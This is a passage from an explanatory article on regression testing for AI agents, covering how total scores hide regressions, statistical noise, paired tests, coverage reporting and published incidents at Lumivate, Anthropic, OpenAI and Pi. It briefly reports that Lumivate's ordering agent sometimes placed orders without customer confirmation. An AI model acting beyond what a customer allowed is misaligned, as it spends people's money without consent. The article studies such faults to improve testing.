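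But some faults in single calls do reach the user. In another experiment, Gurram ran seven models on the same tasks twice, and in one of the runs secretly changed one argument of the first tool call, for example to request the weather in Manchester instead of London. The error rate rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. The grader counted a run as wrong unless the agent later made the correct call, so the result mainly shows how rarely these agents noticed that something was wrong. Gurram used old models, such as GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and newer ones may notice more often.

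Milev and colleagues also tested whether fixing the faults that ToolFuzz found would help an agent complete its tasks. They had a model rewrite the tools' descriptions using ToolFuzz's findings, then ran the agent on tasks that were not used in the rewriting. For comparison, they had GPT-4o rewrite the descriptions without the findings.

| Tools | Original descriptions | Best rewrite without ToolFuzz's findings | Rewrite with the findings |
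|---|---|---|---|
| Command line | 21.5% | 25.4% | 30.4% |
| File management | 22.2% | 31.9% | 33.4% |
| GitHub | 62.6% | 64.5% | 68.8% |

The component test led to better results for the agent, but for the file tools, most of the gain came from the rewriting, and the findings added only 1.5 points. Milev and colleagues could separate these two effects only because they also ran the whole agent.

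Gorinova and colleagues accept that end-to-end scores reflect real use, and object only to relying on them alone. One way to combine end-to-end and component tests is to treat the component tests as a minimum standard, not as a score to maximise. For example, the refund tool must never pay the same refund twice, and the team gets no credit for meeting that requirement. Setting a standard for search is harder because there is no obvious minimum. If a new search tool raises recall from 80% to 85%, the shop's developers still have to run the whole agent to find out whether more customers get the right refund.

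## How a total score can hide a regression

Even a test of the whole agent can miss a regression, because the total score can change little or not at all when something breaks. This happens when the regression affects only a small share of the tests (dilution), when gains elsewhere cancel the losses (offsetting), or when random variation is as large as the drop (noise).

### Dilution

A total score is a weighted average of the slice scores. If one slice has weight w and falls by d points while the others stay the same, the total falls by w × d. Suppose the shop tests its agent on 500 conversations, 25 of which are refunds for damaged goods, and the agent passes 80% of every slice. Then the new search tool starts returning last year's policy, and the agent refuses 15 customers it used to refund. The refund slice falls from 80% to 20%. Because that slice makes up only 5% of the test, the total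 falls by 5% of 60 points, or 3 points.

Giving every slice the same weight doesn't help much. With 20 slices, a 60-point fall in one lowers the total by only 3 points.

*Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of agents that help to maintain industrial equipment. Letting the model reason at length before answering raised its score for clarity from 61% to 92%, but its scores for retrieving data and for calling other agents in the right order didn't change, and its overall score stayed similar. An average would hide a loss of the same size in the same way. A total also leaves out whatever the benchmark doesn't measure. In the same paper, two agent designs had similar scores on single requests, but one took 4.2 times as long as the other over the later turns of a conversation.

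### Offsetting

Suppose half of the shop's tasks need the search tool, and the agent passes 70% of each half. The developers install a better model and the faulty search tool in the same release. The pass rate rises to 84% on the tasks that don't need search and falls to 56% on the tasks that do. The total is still 70% (0.5 × 84% + 0.5 × 56%).

The new search tool probably did more damage than the 14-point fall suggests. If the better model would have raised the search half to 84% as well, the new tool lowered that half's score by 28 points and the total score by 14. The developers could have found this out by testing the new model with the old search tool before changing the tool.

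Offsetting can also happen within a slice, when some tasks start to pass and others start to fail. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) calls it a "negative flip" when a new version scores better overall but gets a case wrong that the old version got right. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) measured such changes in commercial language models by asking each question many times. It found both reliable improvements and reliable regressions in all nine combinations of a model upgrade and a benchmark that it covered. In the six where the total rose, the new model did reliably worse on between 4.4% and 8.3% of the questions.

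One remedy is to report gains and losses separately. *The Regression Tax* (2026) does this for agents tested on the same 486 document and spreadsheet tasks with and without "skills", which are packages of instructions for particular kinds of work. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) also reports churn, which measures how much behaviour changed regardless of the net effect. If the shop's 70% came from 500 tasks, at least 35 tasks were gained and 35 lost, so at least 70 results changed even though the net change was zero.

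### Noise

An agent that passes 80% of one set of 500 tasks would probably score slightly differently on another set, or on the same set a second time. The standard error estimates the typical size of this variation. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the formula for tasks that an agent either passes or fails: √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the pass rate and n is the number of tasks. For the shop's agent, this is √(0.8 × 0.2/500), or about 1.8 percentage points.

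The difference between two versions' scores includes the error in both. If the two tests are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(1.8² + 1.8²), or about 2.5 points. By convention, a difference counts as evidence of a real change only if it is at least about twice its standard error, or about 5 points here. A real fall of 3 points would produce a difference that large only about one time in five, so developers who looked only at the total would usually miss the 15 wrongly refused customers. For an 80% chance of detecting the fall, they would need about 2,900 tasks for each version.

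Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much scores vary between runs. They tested three models in two harnesses, with two settings for the randomness of the model's output. They ran each of the twelve combinations ten times on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems, for a total of 60,000 task runs. Depending on the combination, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, even though the agent had not changed.

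Setting the randomness to zero didn't remove the variation. In two such runs on the same task, a model's outputs began identically, then differed slightly in wording. In one run, the model then searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place. In the other, it searched the whole folder and solved the task.

### Comparing the same tasks

Developers can reduce the noise by giving both versions the same tasks and comparing the results task by task. Some tasks are hard for every version, and a paired comparison removes the variation this causes. Miller calls the improvement "free" because the developers don't have to run anything extra.

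McNemar's test, which *The Regression Tax* uses, shows how this works. It ignores every task on which both versions passed or both failed, and checks whether the remaining tasks split more unevenly than coin flips would. A simple version divides the difference between losses and gains by the square root of their sum. A result above about 2 is evidence of a real change. Each row below describes the same 3-point fall on 500 tasks:

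| Tasks lost | Tasks gained | Net loss | Test result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 15 | 3.9 |
| 20 | 5 | 15 | 3.0 |
| 48 | 33 | 15 | 1.7 |

The fall is clear in the first two rows but not in the last, which is the most typical. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the standard error of a paired difference is usually about as large as that of a single score. For the shop, that means a standard error of 1.8 points instead of 2.5, so a fall would have to reach about 3.5 points to be clear.

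Many results change between runs because the agent is inconsistent. If it has a 75% chance of passing a task, two runs of the same version will disagree on that task 37.5% of the time (2 × 0.75 × 0.25). A list of tasks that passed last week and failed today will include many that the agent hasn't become worse at. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* found 457 reliable changes in performance on individual questions, and a single answer from each model couldn't have established any of them.

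Averaging several runs of each task reduces this part of the noise. In an example from Wang, two versions of a model in training were tested on SWE-bench Verified. With one answer per task, the paired difference was 1.7 times its standard error. After averaging over five consecutive checkpoints (saved copies of the model), it was 3.5 times. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point change with 80% probability takes about nine full runs of each version, and a 1-point change takes 36. The same formula gives four runs for a 3-point change.

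Those figures cover only the variation between runs on a fixed set of tasks, not the chance that these 500 tasks are unusual. Wang considers it essential to account for that chance when judging a model's general ability. A regression test can partly do without this, since a lower score on the same tasks shows that the agent has changed. The developers would still have to ask whether the shop's other customers would notice the change.

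If the 25 refund tasks are the same conversation with different products swapped in, they provide much less evidence than 25 unrelated conversations would. Miller found that the standard error for one reading test, with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, tripled after he allowed for questions that shared a passage.

### What slices cost

The regression is visible in the refund slice but not in the total score. The slice's score fell 60 points, more than five times the standard error of the difference, which is 11 points for 25 tasks even without pairing the results by task. But the slice is too small to reveal a mild regression, since a fall of less than about 22 points could be chance.

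Checking many slices also produces false alarms. If the developers check 20 independent slices and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm in each, they have a 64% chance of at least one when nothing has changed. They can require stronger evidence from each slice, but then they will miss more of the smaller faults. The large drop in the refund slice would easily meet the stricter standard.

*AgentEval* (2026) describes a system that scores each step of an agent's work separately. In simulated updates, end-to-end scoring needed four times as many test cases as this system to detect regressions equally well. During a pilot with working agents, the system flagged 23 possible regressions, of which 8 were genuine, 12 borderline and 3 false. One flag led a team to reverse a prompt change within hours, after the agent had begun to fill in account lookups badly.

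### Seven deliberate faults in an ordering agent

Developers can avoid random variation when testing the parts of an agent that don't use the model. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) did this in *Layer-Isolated Evaluation* with an agent that takes food and drink orders, run by their employer, Lumivate. They divided the agent into layers, such as matching a customer's words to menu items, breaking a request into smaller goals, recalculating prices and deciding when to escalate. Each layer has its own tests, which check exact outputs without calling a language model.

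The suite has 238 cases and 23 slices, four of which are empty. The agent passed every case at the start. 225 of the cases test individual layers and run in 2.39 seconds altogether, and the other 13 are older end-to-end cases. The company scores every proposed change on each slice, and blocks the change if any slice's score falls below the recorded one.

To test whether this would locate a fault, Zhang and colleagues broke one layer at a time, ran the whole suite again and recorded which slices changed. They broke seven layers, but left the safety and pricing code alone. The case counts in this table follow from the percentages they published:

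| Fault | Cases lost in its own slice | Fall in that slice | Cases lost in the suite | Fall in the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope requests never rejected | 4 of 11 | 36 points | 4 | 1.7 points |
| Signals of customer intent missing | 5 of 20 | 25 points | 10 | 4.2 points |
| Agent never escalates | 8 of 16 | 50 points | 11 | 4.6 points |
| Defence scan lets everything through | 12 of 19 | 63 points | 12 | 5.0 points |
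| Customer messages not reworded | 12 of 15 | 80 points | 14 | 5.9 points |
| Requests not divided into goals | 10 of 11 | 91 points | 14 | 5.9 points |
| Menu matching returns nothing | 20 of 21 | 95 points | 63 | 26.5 points |

The out-of-scope gate, which is meant to turn away requests unrelated to the shop, shows how a total score can dilute a regression. Breaking the gate made 4 of the 11 cases in its slice fail and none elsewhere, so the total across 238 cases fell by only 1.7 points. Even if all 11 had failed, the total would have fallen by only 4.6 points.

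The last fault did much wider damage because later layers depend on the menu matching. It changed nine slices, and a small slice on allergens fell from 100% to zero. The broken layer's own slice fell furthest in five of the seven experiments. It fell second furthest in the other two, where the broken layer supplies information to others. In the experiment on customer intent, for instance, the slice for general questions lost 5 of its 6 cases. A developer could use this pattern to help locate a fault, since a fall in one slice suggests a local fault, while falls in many slices suggest a fault in something they share.

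A flaw in the test software distorted the results in an early version of the experiment. An order placed in one run of the suite was still in the system during the next run and made other cases fail, so the same slices appeared to be affected by every fault. Zhang and colleagues noticed this when they ran the suite twice with no faults and some scores still changed. They then started each run with a fresh copy of the system.

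They also tested the same seven faults on 16 new cases, using the menu of Starbucks in Singapore. The slice matching each fault fell by 50 to 100 points, and only the menu-matching fault affected other slices. This supports the claim that slices can locate faults. It doesn't reproduce the dilution, because the total fell by 6 to 38 points. With 16 cases, each one is worth about 6 points of the total.

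### Limits of the experiment

The total was bound to fall only slightly whenever the damage stayed mostly within one slice, because each of the seven slices that Zhang and colleagues targeted holds less than a tenth of the cases. They present this small fall as a discovery. Their total starts at exactly 100% and doesn't vary between runs, so any fall means that something has changed, yet they describe a 1.7-point fall as easy to lose in the variation between runs. A developer would overlook 1.7 points only in a noisy total, such as a live agent's success rate, and the experiment didn't measure one. The total was the pooled pass rate of component cases and the 13 older cases, so it doesn't show how many customers would have received the wrong order.

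The score on the matching slice was also nearly certain to fall, as the authors acknowledge, because they wrote each slice to check a particular layer. The more informative result is that the scores on most other slices hardly changed. But the authors chose the faults themselves, and unplanned faults may be harder to locate.

The study took two regressions from the agent's history that the company had already repaired, restored the faulty code and ran the suite. One made the out-of-scope gate reject legitimate questions about what the agent could do. The other stopped the agent from working out which earlier suggestion a customer meant. The suite missed both, as neither changed the score on any slice. This is a small sample, but it is the study's only test of real faults.

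A score of 100% also shows only that the agent still does what it did when the company recorded the baseline. If the agent was charging the wrong price then, and the baseline lists that price as correct, fixing the price would make the tests fail.

### Reporting an untested slice as untested

A more serious fault was in the step that stops the agent from placing an order until the customer confirms it. The agent had sometimes placed orders without confirmation. Lumivate's repairs overcorrected, and in about half of the conversations from the affected period, the agent failed to place orders that customers had explicitly confirmed. The automatic quality signal barely changed, and people found the fault only by reading the conversations.

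This incident is weak evidence for dilution, because the signal had another problem. A companion paper, *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026), examines 100 conversations in which human reviewers had confirmed 23 defects. The automatic gate flagged none of them. A language model was scoring the conversations for quality, but nobody had connected its scores to the gate, which failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. In a later set of 220 conversations, the model wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125, and the gate passed every one. The missing connection therefore probably caused the flat signal, and no change in the weights would have helped.

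The component tests wouldn't have caught the fault either, because the slice that checks whether the agent chooses the right tool had no cases. An ordinary average omits empty slices, so a suite can score 100% with an important part untested. Developers can also raise such an average by deleting failing tests.

Lumivate's suite is stricter. It reports a slice with no cases as "uncovered", never as 100%, and treats a slice that loses all its cases as a failure. At the time of the study, the tool-choice slice and three slices for memory and personalisation were labelled "uncovered". Any team could easily adopt this rule, but someone still has to write the missing tests. The tool-choice slice was still empty when Zhang and colleagues described the incident.

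The rule also can't detect a slice that tests the wrong things. The out-of-scope slice had 11 cases, so it counted as covered, but it stayed at 100% when the researchers restored the fault that made the gate reject legitimate questions. Separate slices for requests the gate should reject and requests it should accept would have made such a gap easier to see.

### Testing whole workflows statistically

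Tests that run without the model can't detect a regression in the model's behaviour, such as starting to refund a kettle that arrived 90 days ago. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a system for testing the complete agent, including the model. The system runs the same scenario many times and gives one of three verdicts: pass, fail or inconclusive.

Suppose the shop requires a pass rate of 85% on the kettle task. If the agent succeeds in 45 of 50 trials, its observed rate is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 79% to 96%. The true rate could be below the requirement, so the verdict is inconclusive. With 180 successes in 200 trials, the lower end of the interval is just above 85%, so the agent passes. AgentAssay gives each scenario its own verdict and fails the whole suite if any scenario fails, so a success in one scenario can't offset a failure in another. It also adjusts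 for the number of scenarios to limit false alarms.

Running this many trials is expensive, so AgentAssay can check the results after each trial and stop once the evidence is strong enough. In Bhardwaj's experiments, this reduced the average number of trials from 100 to 22. But the agents passed every trial, and a test can stop earlier when there are no failures. The reduction would probably be smaller for an agent that sometimes fails.

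AgentAssay also makes a "fingerprint" of each trace, a short list of numbers such as how often the agent used each tool, how many steps it took and how long its output was. Bhardwaj reports that the fingerprints had an 86% chance of detecting changes in behaviour, compared with 0% for pass rates. No pass rate fell during the experiments, so this result doesn't show that fingerprints are better at detecting regressions. Some changes they detect, such as a longer answer, may be harmless. When the paper appeared, experiments with deliberately introduced regressions were still in preparation.

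The system's largest claimed saving, 100%, comes from analysing stored traces without running the agent again. These traces can show which tools the tests have exercised, but not what a new version will do. Bhardwaj accepts that testing a new version requires at least some live runs.

Like Lumivate's suite, AgentAssay reports gaps in the tests. If the tests use three of an agent's ten tools, tool coverage is 30%. AgentAssay multiplies five kinds of coverage together and takes the fifth root, so the overall figure is zero if any of them is zero. It can then send the release to a person for review, even if every scenario passed.

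Zhang and colleagues regard the two approaches as complementary. The exact tests take less time, which is a reason to run them on every change and test the live agent less often. By Bhardwaj's formula, reliably detecting a fall from 90% to 80% in one scenario takes about 215 trials of each version. A typical conversation with Lumivate's agent lasts 73 seconds, so running those trials one after another would take more than four hours per version.

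## Regressions that reached users, and the tests that missed them

Most of the faults in Lumivate's experiment were deliberate. Other faults have got past a company's tests and reached its users, and in a few cases the company or an outside programmer has published the details. For each of these cases, we can ask what kind of test would have caught the fault.

### Three changes to Claude Code

In March and April 2026, some users of Claude Code complained that it had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product. None of these changes affected programs that call the same models directly, so the faults were in the harness and its settings.

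| Change | In effect | Whom it affected | What Anthropic's tests showed before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March to 7 April | Users who kept the default | Slightly worse results, much shorter waits |
| Old reasoning removed after a break | 26 March to 10 April | Users who returned to a session after more than an hour | No fault |
| A limit on the length of replies | 16 to 20 April | Users of three models, including the new Opus 4.7 | No regression |

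The first change was to reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks before it answers or acts. In February, Anthropic had set the default for Opus 4.6 to high, and some users then waited so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In internal tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results and was much faster on most tasks. Anthropic made medium the default and explained why in a message inside the product. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most users left it at medium, so in April Anthropic changed the default back to high.

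The internal tests did detect this loss, although InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* lists the change among those they failed to catch. Anthropic misjudged how much users would mind the loss, and more tests of the same kind wouldn't have corrected that. A trial with a small share of users might have. The tests may also have understated the loss. Users told Anthropic that they would rather have high effort by default and turn it down for simple tasks, which suggests that they noticed the loss mainly on hard ones. If the internal tests contained many simple tasks, the average score would have made the loss look smaller. Anthropic hasn't published the scores, so this is a guess.

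### The session left idle for an hour

The second change had a bug. Each time the user sends a message, Claude Code sends the model the conversation so far, including the model's own earlier reasoning. Anthropic's servers keep a processed copy of this text, called a cache, so that they don't have to process it all again. After a long break the copy is gone, so the next message is slow and expensive. According to InfoQ, Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team said that in an extreme case, a conversation of 900,000 tokens (short pieces of text), one message after a break would use a significant part of the user's allowance. Anthropic tried to make the first message after a break cheaper by leaving out the old reasoning.

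The harness should have done this once per break, but after a session had been idle for an hour, every later request made the server keep only the latest block of reasoning. If the user sent a message while Claude was in the middle of using a tool, Claude lost even its reasoning about the current step. It kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its actions. Users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. The servers also had to reprocess more text, which Anthropic believes is why some users ran through their allowances unusually fast.

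Suppose the customer with the kettle leaves for an hour and a half to find her receipt. The agent has already worked out that it should refund £40 of the £65 order, because the toaster was fine. Under the intended design, it might have to work this out again when she returns. With the bug, it could keep losing its conclusions for the rest of the conversation.

The change passed human and automated reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and daily use by Anthropic's staff. An end-to-end task that runs without a pause never triggers the fault, even if it takes hours, because the agent is never idle. Anthropic doesn't say whether any of its tests included a break. A test with a break would still have passed if it stopped at the first message afterwards, because removing the old reasoning was correct at that point and became a mistake only from the second message on.

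Two unrelated changes made the bug harder to reproduce. One was an experiment on Anthropic's internal servers. The other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week.

A test for this bug has to cover a whole session, but it doesn't need a real hour of waiting or a model. A tester could give the harness scripted model outputs, as Kohl and colleagues do, and a fake clock. The test would run a few turns, move the clock forward by 61 minutes, send three more messages and inspect the requests. The first request may include the instruction to drop old reasoning, but the next two must not. Such a test would take well under a second. Anthropic didn't mention one among its announced remedies, which rely on more staff using the exact public version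 and on better automated code review. When Anthropic later ran its review tool on the faulty code, Opus 4.7 found the bug if it could also see the related code, but Opus 4.6 didn't. That is encouraging, but a trial on one known bug can't show how many false alarms the tool would raise on sound code.

### The line in the prompt

Opus 4.7 writes more than its predecessor, so Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's instructions that limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final reply, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing showed no regression, and Anthropic released the line with the new model on 16 April. While investigating the complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the instructions to measure the effect of each, using a broader set of evaluations. In one evaluation, the length limits caused a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic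 removed the line on 20 April.

This regression lowered the quality of the code, which only a test of the whole agent can measure. The obvious component test would have checked that replies had become shorter, and it would have passed. The first set of evaluations either didn't cover the affected kind of work or was too noisy to detect the loss. Anthropic had reason to look harder, because it already believed that the model's wordiness made it better at difficult problems.

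The 3% drop is weak evidence. Anthropic gives neither the number of tasks nor the margin of error, and when a team runs many evaluations, some scores will fall by chance. The drop appeared in two models, which makes chance less likely, though the tasks were presumably the same for both. Removing one line takes almost no effort, so Anthropic was right to do it anyway. It now plans to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the instructions. Detecting drops this small will take many repeated runs.

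### Why it looked like one vague decline

A user who kept the default effort and never took breaks would have found Claude Code less thorough from 4 March until 7 April. A user who chose high effort but left sessions open over lunch would have noticed nothing until 26 March, when Claude started to forget its plans, and then only after long lunches. If both complained on the same forum, their stories would differ in date and symptom, and a third user who had seen neither problem might tell them they were imagining it.

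The timing of the changes also made the problems harder to diagnose. The first two changes were both in effect for almost two weeks. Anthropic fixed the caching bug three days after restoring high effort, and introduced the length limit six days after that. Average quality across all users would therefore have shown no single day on which things broke or recovered. Anthropic writes that it couldn't at first distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback, and that neither its evaluations nor its staff's own use reproduced the problems.

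Developers can group users' sessions for comparison, just as they group test results. Comparing sessions resumed after a break with other sessions from the same day would have pointed to the caching bug, whatever else was wrong. Real sessions have no answer key, but developers can still measure changes in an agent's behaviour without one. In an audit described by InfoQ, Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude had shifted from reading code first to editing it first. That shift alone doesn't identify a cause, since an agent might read less because it was thinking less or because it had forgotten its plan.

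Anthropic has also promised gradual rollouts for changes that might make the agent less capable. If a random tenth of users gets a change first, any other fault affects both groups equally, so the difference between them measures the effect of that change alone. A gradual rollout would have worked for all three changes, including the one the company had knowingly accepted.

### A fault that only the released version had

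OpenAI had a similar problem with Codex, its own programming agent. After complaints that Codex had got worse, *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reported on 31 October that the Codex team had found no single large cause. The team blamed shifts in behaviour over time and several smaller faults.

At least one fault remained, which Fitch, in *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, dates to a security measure that OpenAI merged on 30 September and released the next day. When Codex ran a command on the user's computer, the command received different environment variables from the ones in the user's own shell. Environment variables are settings that a program inherits when it starts, such as where to look for other software. As Fitch describes it, the program then fell back to another way of working, with no obvious error message. This happened only in released versions on computers set up in certain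 ways. Fitch reported the cause on 8 January 2026, more than three months after the release, and a fix followed within days.

An end-to-end score could easily have missed this, because a command that falls back to a slower method may still finish the job. A component test would have been simple. Developers could have run the same command from the shell and through Codex, printed the variables each time, and investigated any unintended difference. They would have had to run the test on more than one kind of computer and on the released version, because the fault wouldn't have shown up in the version that developers build for themselves. The timeline comes from Fitch, who also found the fault, and it doesn't establish how much of the general dissatisfaction with Codex the fault explains.

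### The fields that Claude invented

An agent can also get worse when its developers haven't changed the harness. Armin Ronacher works on Pi, an open-source harness for programming agents. His *Better Models* (2026) reports that two newer Claude models, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, sometimes misused Pi's file-editing tool, and that the older models didn't.

The tool takes a file name and a list of edits. Each edit has two fields, the old text and the new text. The newer models sometimes added a made-up third field, such as "requireUnique", "matchCase" or "notes". Pi rejected the call and asked the model to try again. In the rejected calls that Ronacher inspected, the old and new text were exactly right.

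Ronacher couldn't reproduce the fault with a fresh request to edit a file, and many longer sessions didn't show it either. He reproduced it only by continuing another programmer's session from its records, where Opus 4.8 failed about 20% of the time. Removing the model's earlier reasoning from the history halved the failure rate. Turning on Anthropic's strict mode, which makes tool calls follow the tool's definition, eliminated the failures. Ronacher doesn't give the number of trials, so the 20% is a rough figure.

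Most of the usual tests would have missed this:

- A code test of the edit tool passes, because the tool is right to reject an unknown field.
- A call test that starts from a fresh prompt, as most of those in BFCL do, passes because the fault needs a history.
- An end-to-end test probably passes too, because the model gets another try. If each attempt failed independently 20% of the time, three in a row would fail less than 1% of the time.

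A call test can catch this fault if it starts in the middle of a session. Developers can store the history up to the point where the model is about to edit a file, ask for the next call 20 times, and count the invalid ones. At a failure rate of 20%, they would have a 99% chance of seeing at least one. They would need a varied collection of stored sessions, since many histories don't trigger the fault. They could also watch for a rise in rejected calls in their end-to-end tests, a number that Anthropic's guide to tools already recommends recording. The harm here was small, usually one wasted call, but such a rise is an early warning that takes little work to get.

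Ronacher hypothesizes that the invented fields come from training. Claude Code's edit tool has a simpler format, with an optional extra field for replacing every match. He found in Claude Code's published code that the program accepts alternative names for fields and silently discards unknown ones. If Anthropic trains its models in Claude Code or something like it, a model could add a stray field and still complete the task and earn its reward, so training would do little to discourage the habit. The model might then add an optional field when calling Pi's tool as well, making up a name because it had learned none for that tool. This would explain why the names varied so much.

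The hypothesis fits the facts, but Ronacher had no access to Anthropic's training, and he calls part of it a guess. He could test some of it without that access by giving the same model, at the same point in the same session, an edit tool in Claude Code's format. If the invented fields disappeared, that would show that the format caused them, though not necessarily that the training did. Pi had previously used a format with a single edit per call, according to the release notes in its code repository (pi-mono's *Changelog*, 2026). The newer format can't be the whole cause, since the older models handled it without trouble.

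Whatever the cause, any tests that Anthropic ran in Claude Code would probably have missed the problem, because that harness discards the extra fields before they do any harm. The makers of other harnesses therefore have to test each new model themselves. In *4th July 2026*, a reply to Ronacher's report, Willison (2026) asks whether they should also offer a different edit tool for each family of models, since OpenAI trains its models on yet another format.

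Pi took a simpler approach. Pi 0.84.2 added experimental strict checking of the model's output and began to accept a single edit that wasn't in a list. According to Pi's *Changelog*, version 0.86.0 made the "strict-prefer" setting the default for the edit tool and four other tools. Anthropic limits how complex tool definitions can be in strict mode, and Ronacher notes that constraining a model's output can make that output worse in other ways.

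### Warnings that nobody acted on

A test can also detect a fault without anyone finding out. This happened at Lumivate, where nobody had connected the language model that judged conversations to the gate that missed all 23 defects. (A program generated the conversations, so these particular defects didn't reach customers.)

Connecting the judge would have fixed only part of the problem. Zhang and colleagues report that it could score only three things: whether the agent understood the customer's intent, whether it kept to the brand's voice, and whether it personalised its replies. The judge had no category for losing track of the cart or ignoring a confirmation. In the later set of 220 conversations, it wrote 114 notes about such faults, and in 113 of those cases it gave the low score to brand voice. Developers who looked only at the scores would have tried to fix the agent's tone. Half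 of the 30 recurring problems that people found in the agent fit none of the three categories.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the judge usually detected the defects, which were then lost because of the categories and the missing connection. Their data don't quite establish this, because nobody checked whether the judge's notes were right. The judge reported a possible bug in 57% of the 220 conversations. When two people read a sample of 80 generated conversations without seeing the judge's output, one marked defects in 15 and the other in 9. If the two sets were similar, many of the judge's notes were false alarms, and a gate that acted on all of them would have blocked more than half of the conversations.

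The judge did moderately well at catching faults visible in a single reply, such as an invented statistic or an answer in the wrong language, but badly at catching faults that depended on how turns related to each other. In one test conversation, a customer asks for the total for a flat white, asks two questions about caffeine, and then tells the agent to confirm the order. To check whether the agent placed the right order at the right price, a judge has to look back three turns. Zhang and colleagues propose showing the judge the cart before and after each turn, but they haven't tried this.

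A test can catch this kind of fault without a judge. In a scripted conversation, whoever writes the test knows what the customer wanted and whether she confirmed, so a program can check the orders afterwards, as τ-bench does. That check would have caught both the orders the agent placed without permission and the confirmed orders it failed to place. Lumivate would still need the judge to catch rude replies and made-up statistics.

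A gate's reported defect rate is also hard to interpret without knowing how many defects it misses. If a gate catches 20% of defective conversations and raises no false alarms, a reported rate of 10% implies a true rate of 50%. But a reported rate of zero can't be scaled up this way. The only way to estimate the true rate is for people to read some conversations, and they miss defects too. The two readers marked 16 of the 80 conversations between them, and agreed on only 8.

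Reviewers also have to keep reading conversations after the repairs. In a later batch of 160 conversations, they confirmed 85 problems, including several old faults that had returned after Lumivate fixed them. The gate missed these too. Once developers have fixed a fault, they know exactly which conversation to turn into a permanent test.

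## Whether scores for the parts explain the score of the whole

If each part added a fixed amount to an agent's score, developers could measure the parts separately and add up the results. They can check this by swapping parts in a whole agent and seeing whether each swap has the same effect whatever the other parts are. Pi's edit tool caused no problems for older Claude models but did for two newer ones, so how well it worked depended on the model.

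### Two models and two search tools

Suppose the shop is choosing between two models and two search tools, and runs all four combinations on its 500 tasks. The scores, invented for this example, are percentages:

| | Old search tool | New search tool | Effect of the new tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 70 | +10 |
| Model B | 72 | 68 | −4 |
| Effect of choosing B | +12 | −2 | |

The new tool raises the score by 10 points with model A and lowers it by 4 with model B, so the shop would not get the average gain of 3 points with either model.

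The averages can also lead to a bad choice. Model B averages 70 and model A 65, while the new tool averages 69 and the old one 66. A developer who picked the model and tool with the higher averages would combine model B with the new tool. That combination scores 68, which is lower than two of the other three.

Statisticians call this an interaction. Its size is the new tool's effect with model B minus its effect with the other model, here −4 − 10 = −14 points. If the effects of the model and the tool added together, the interaction would be zero, and model B with the new tool would score 72 + 10 = 82.

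An interaction is harder to measure than a difference between two scores because it depends on four scores, each with its own error. With independent tests of 500 tasks, the standard error of this interaction is about 4 points, so an interaction smaller than about 8 points could easily be due to chance. Finding no interaction in a small test therefore doesn't rule one out.

### Swapping the search tool while the documents stay fixed

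BrowseComp is a benchmark of hard factual questions that agents answer by searching the live web, so its scores depend partly on a commercial search engine that keeps changing. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) replaced the web with a fixed collection of 100,195 documents. For each of 830 questions, people confirmed that the collection contained the evidence needed and marked the relevant documents. Most of the other documents are decoys, which are pages that a web search finds for fragments of the questions. Researchers can then change the model or the search tool while keeping everything else the same, and *CORE* (2026) still uses the full set this way.

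Chen and colleagues ran ten models, now outdated, with two search tools. BM25 is an old method that matches words. Qwen3-Embedding-8B is a neural network that compares meanings. These are the results for seven of the models:

| Model | Accuracy with BM25 | Accuracy with the neural tool | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% | 14.2 points |
| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% | 14.2 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.0% | 28.7% | 9.6 points |
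| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 36.1% | 20.6 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% | 20.8 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.3% | 36.8% | 22.4 points |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.5% | 10.4% | 6.9 points |

The neural tool helped every model, but by very different amounts, which changed the models' ranking. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored almost 5 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4 with BM25 but 8 points lower with the neural tool, and both differences are too large to be explained by the sample of questions. Gemini may have gained less from the neural tool because it made about 6 searches per question with it, compared with Sonnet's 9 or so, and therefore had fewer chances to benefit from better results. The experiment didn't test this explanation.

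The researchers also gave five search tools an output test. They submitted each question whole and measured how much of the marked evidence appeared in the first five results. BM25 found 1.2% of it and the best neural tool found 14.5%, with the other three in between. The researchers then ran two models, Qwen3-32B and Search-R1, with each tool. Ranking the tools by the models' accuracy gave the same order as the output test.

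The output test was a poor guide to the size of the gain, however. The best tool found 12 times as much evidence as BM25 on that test, but raised GPT-5's accuracy by only a quarter. With BM25, GPT-5 made 23 searches per question in its own words, rather than searching for the whole question at once. It found 62% of the evidence this way, although BM25 had scored 1.2% on the output test. A developer who saw only the output test might have rejected BM25.

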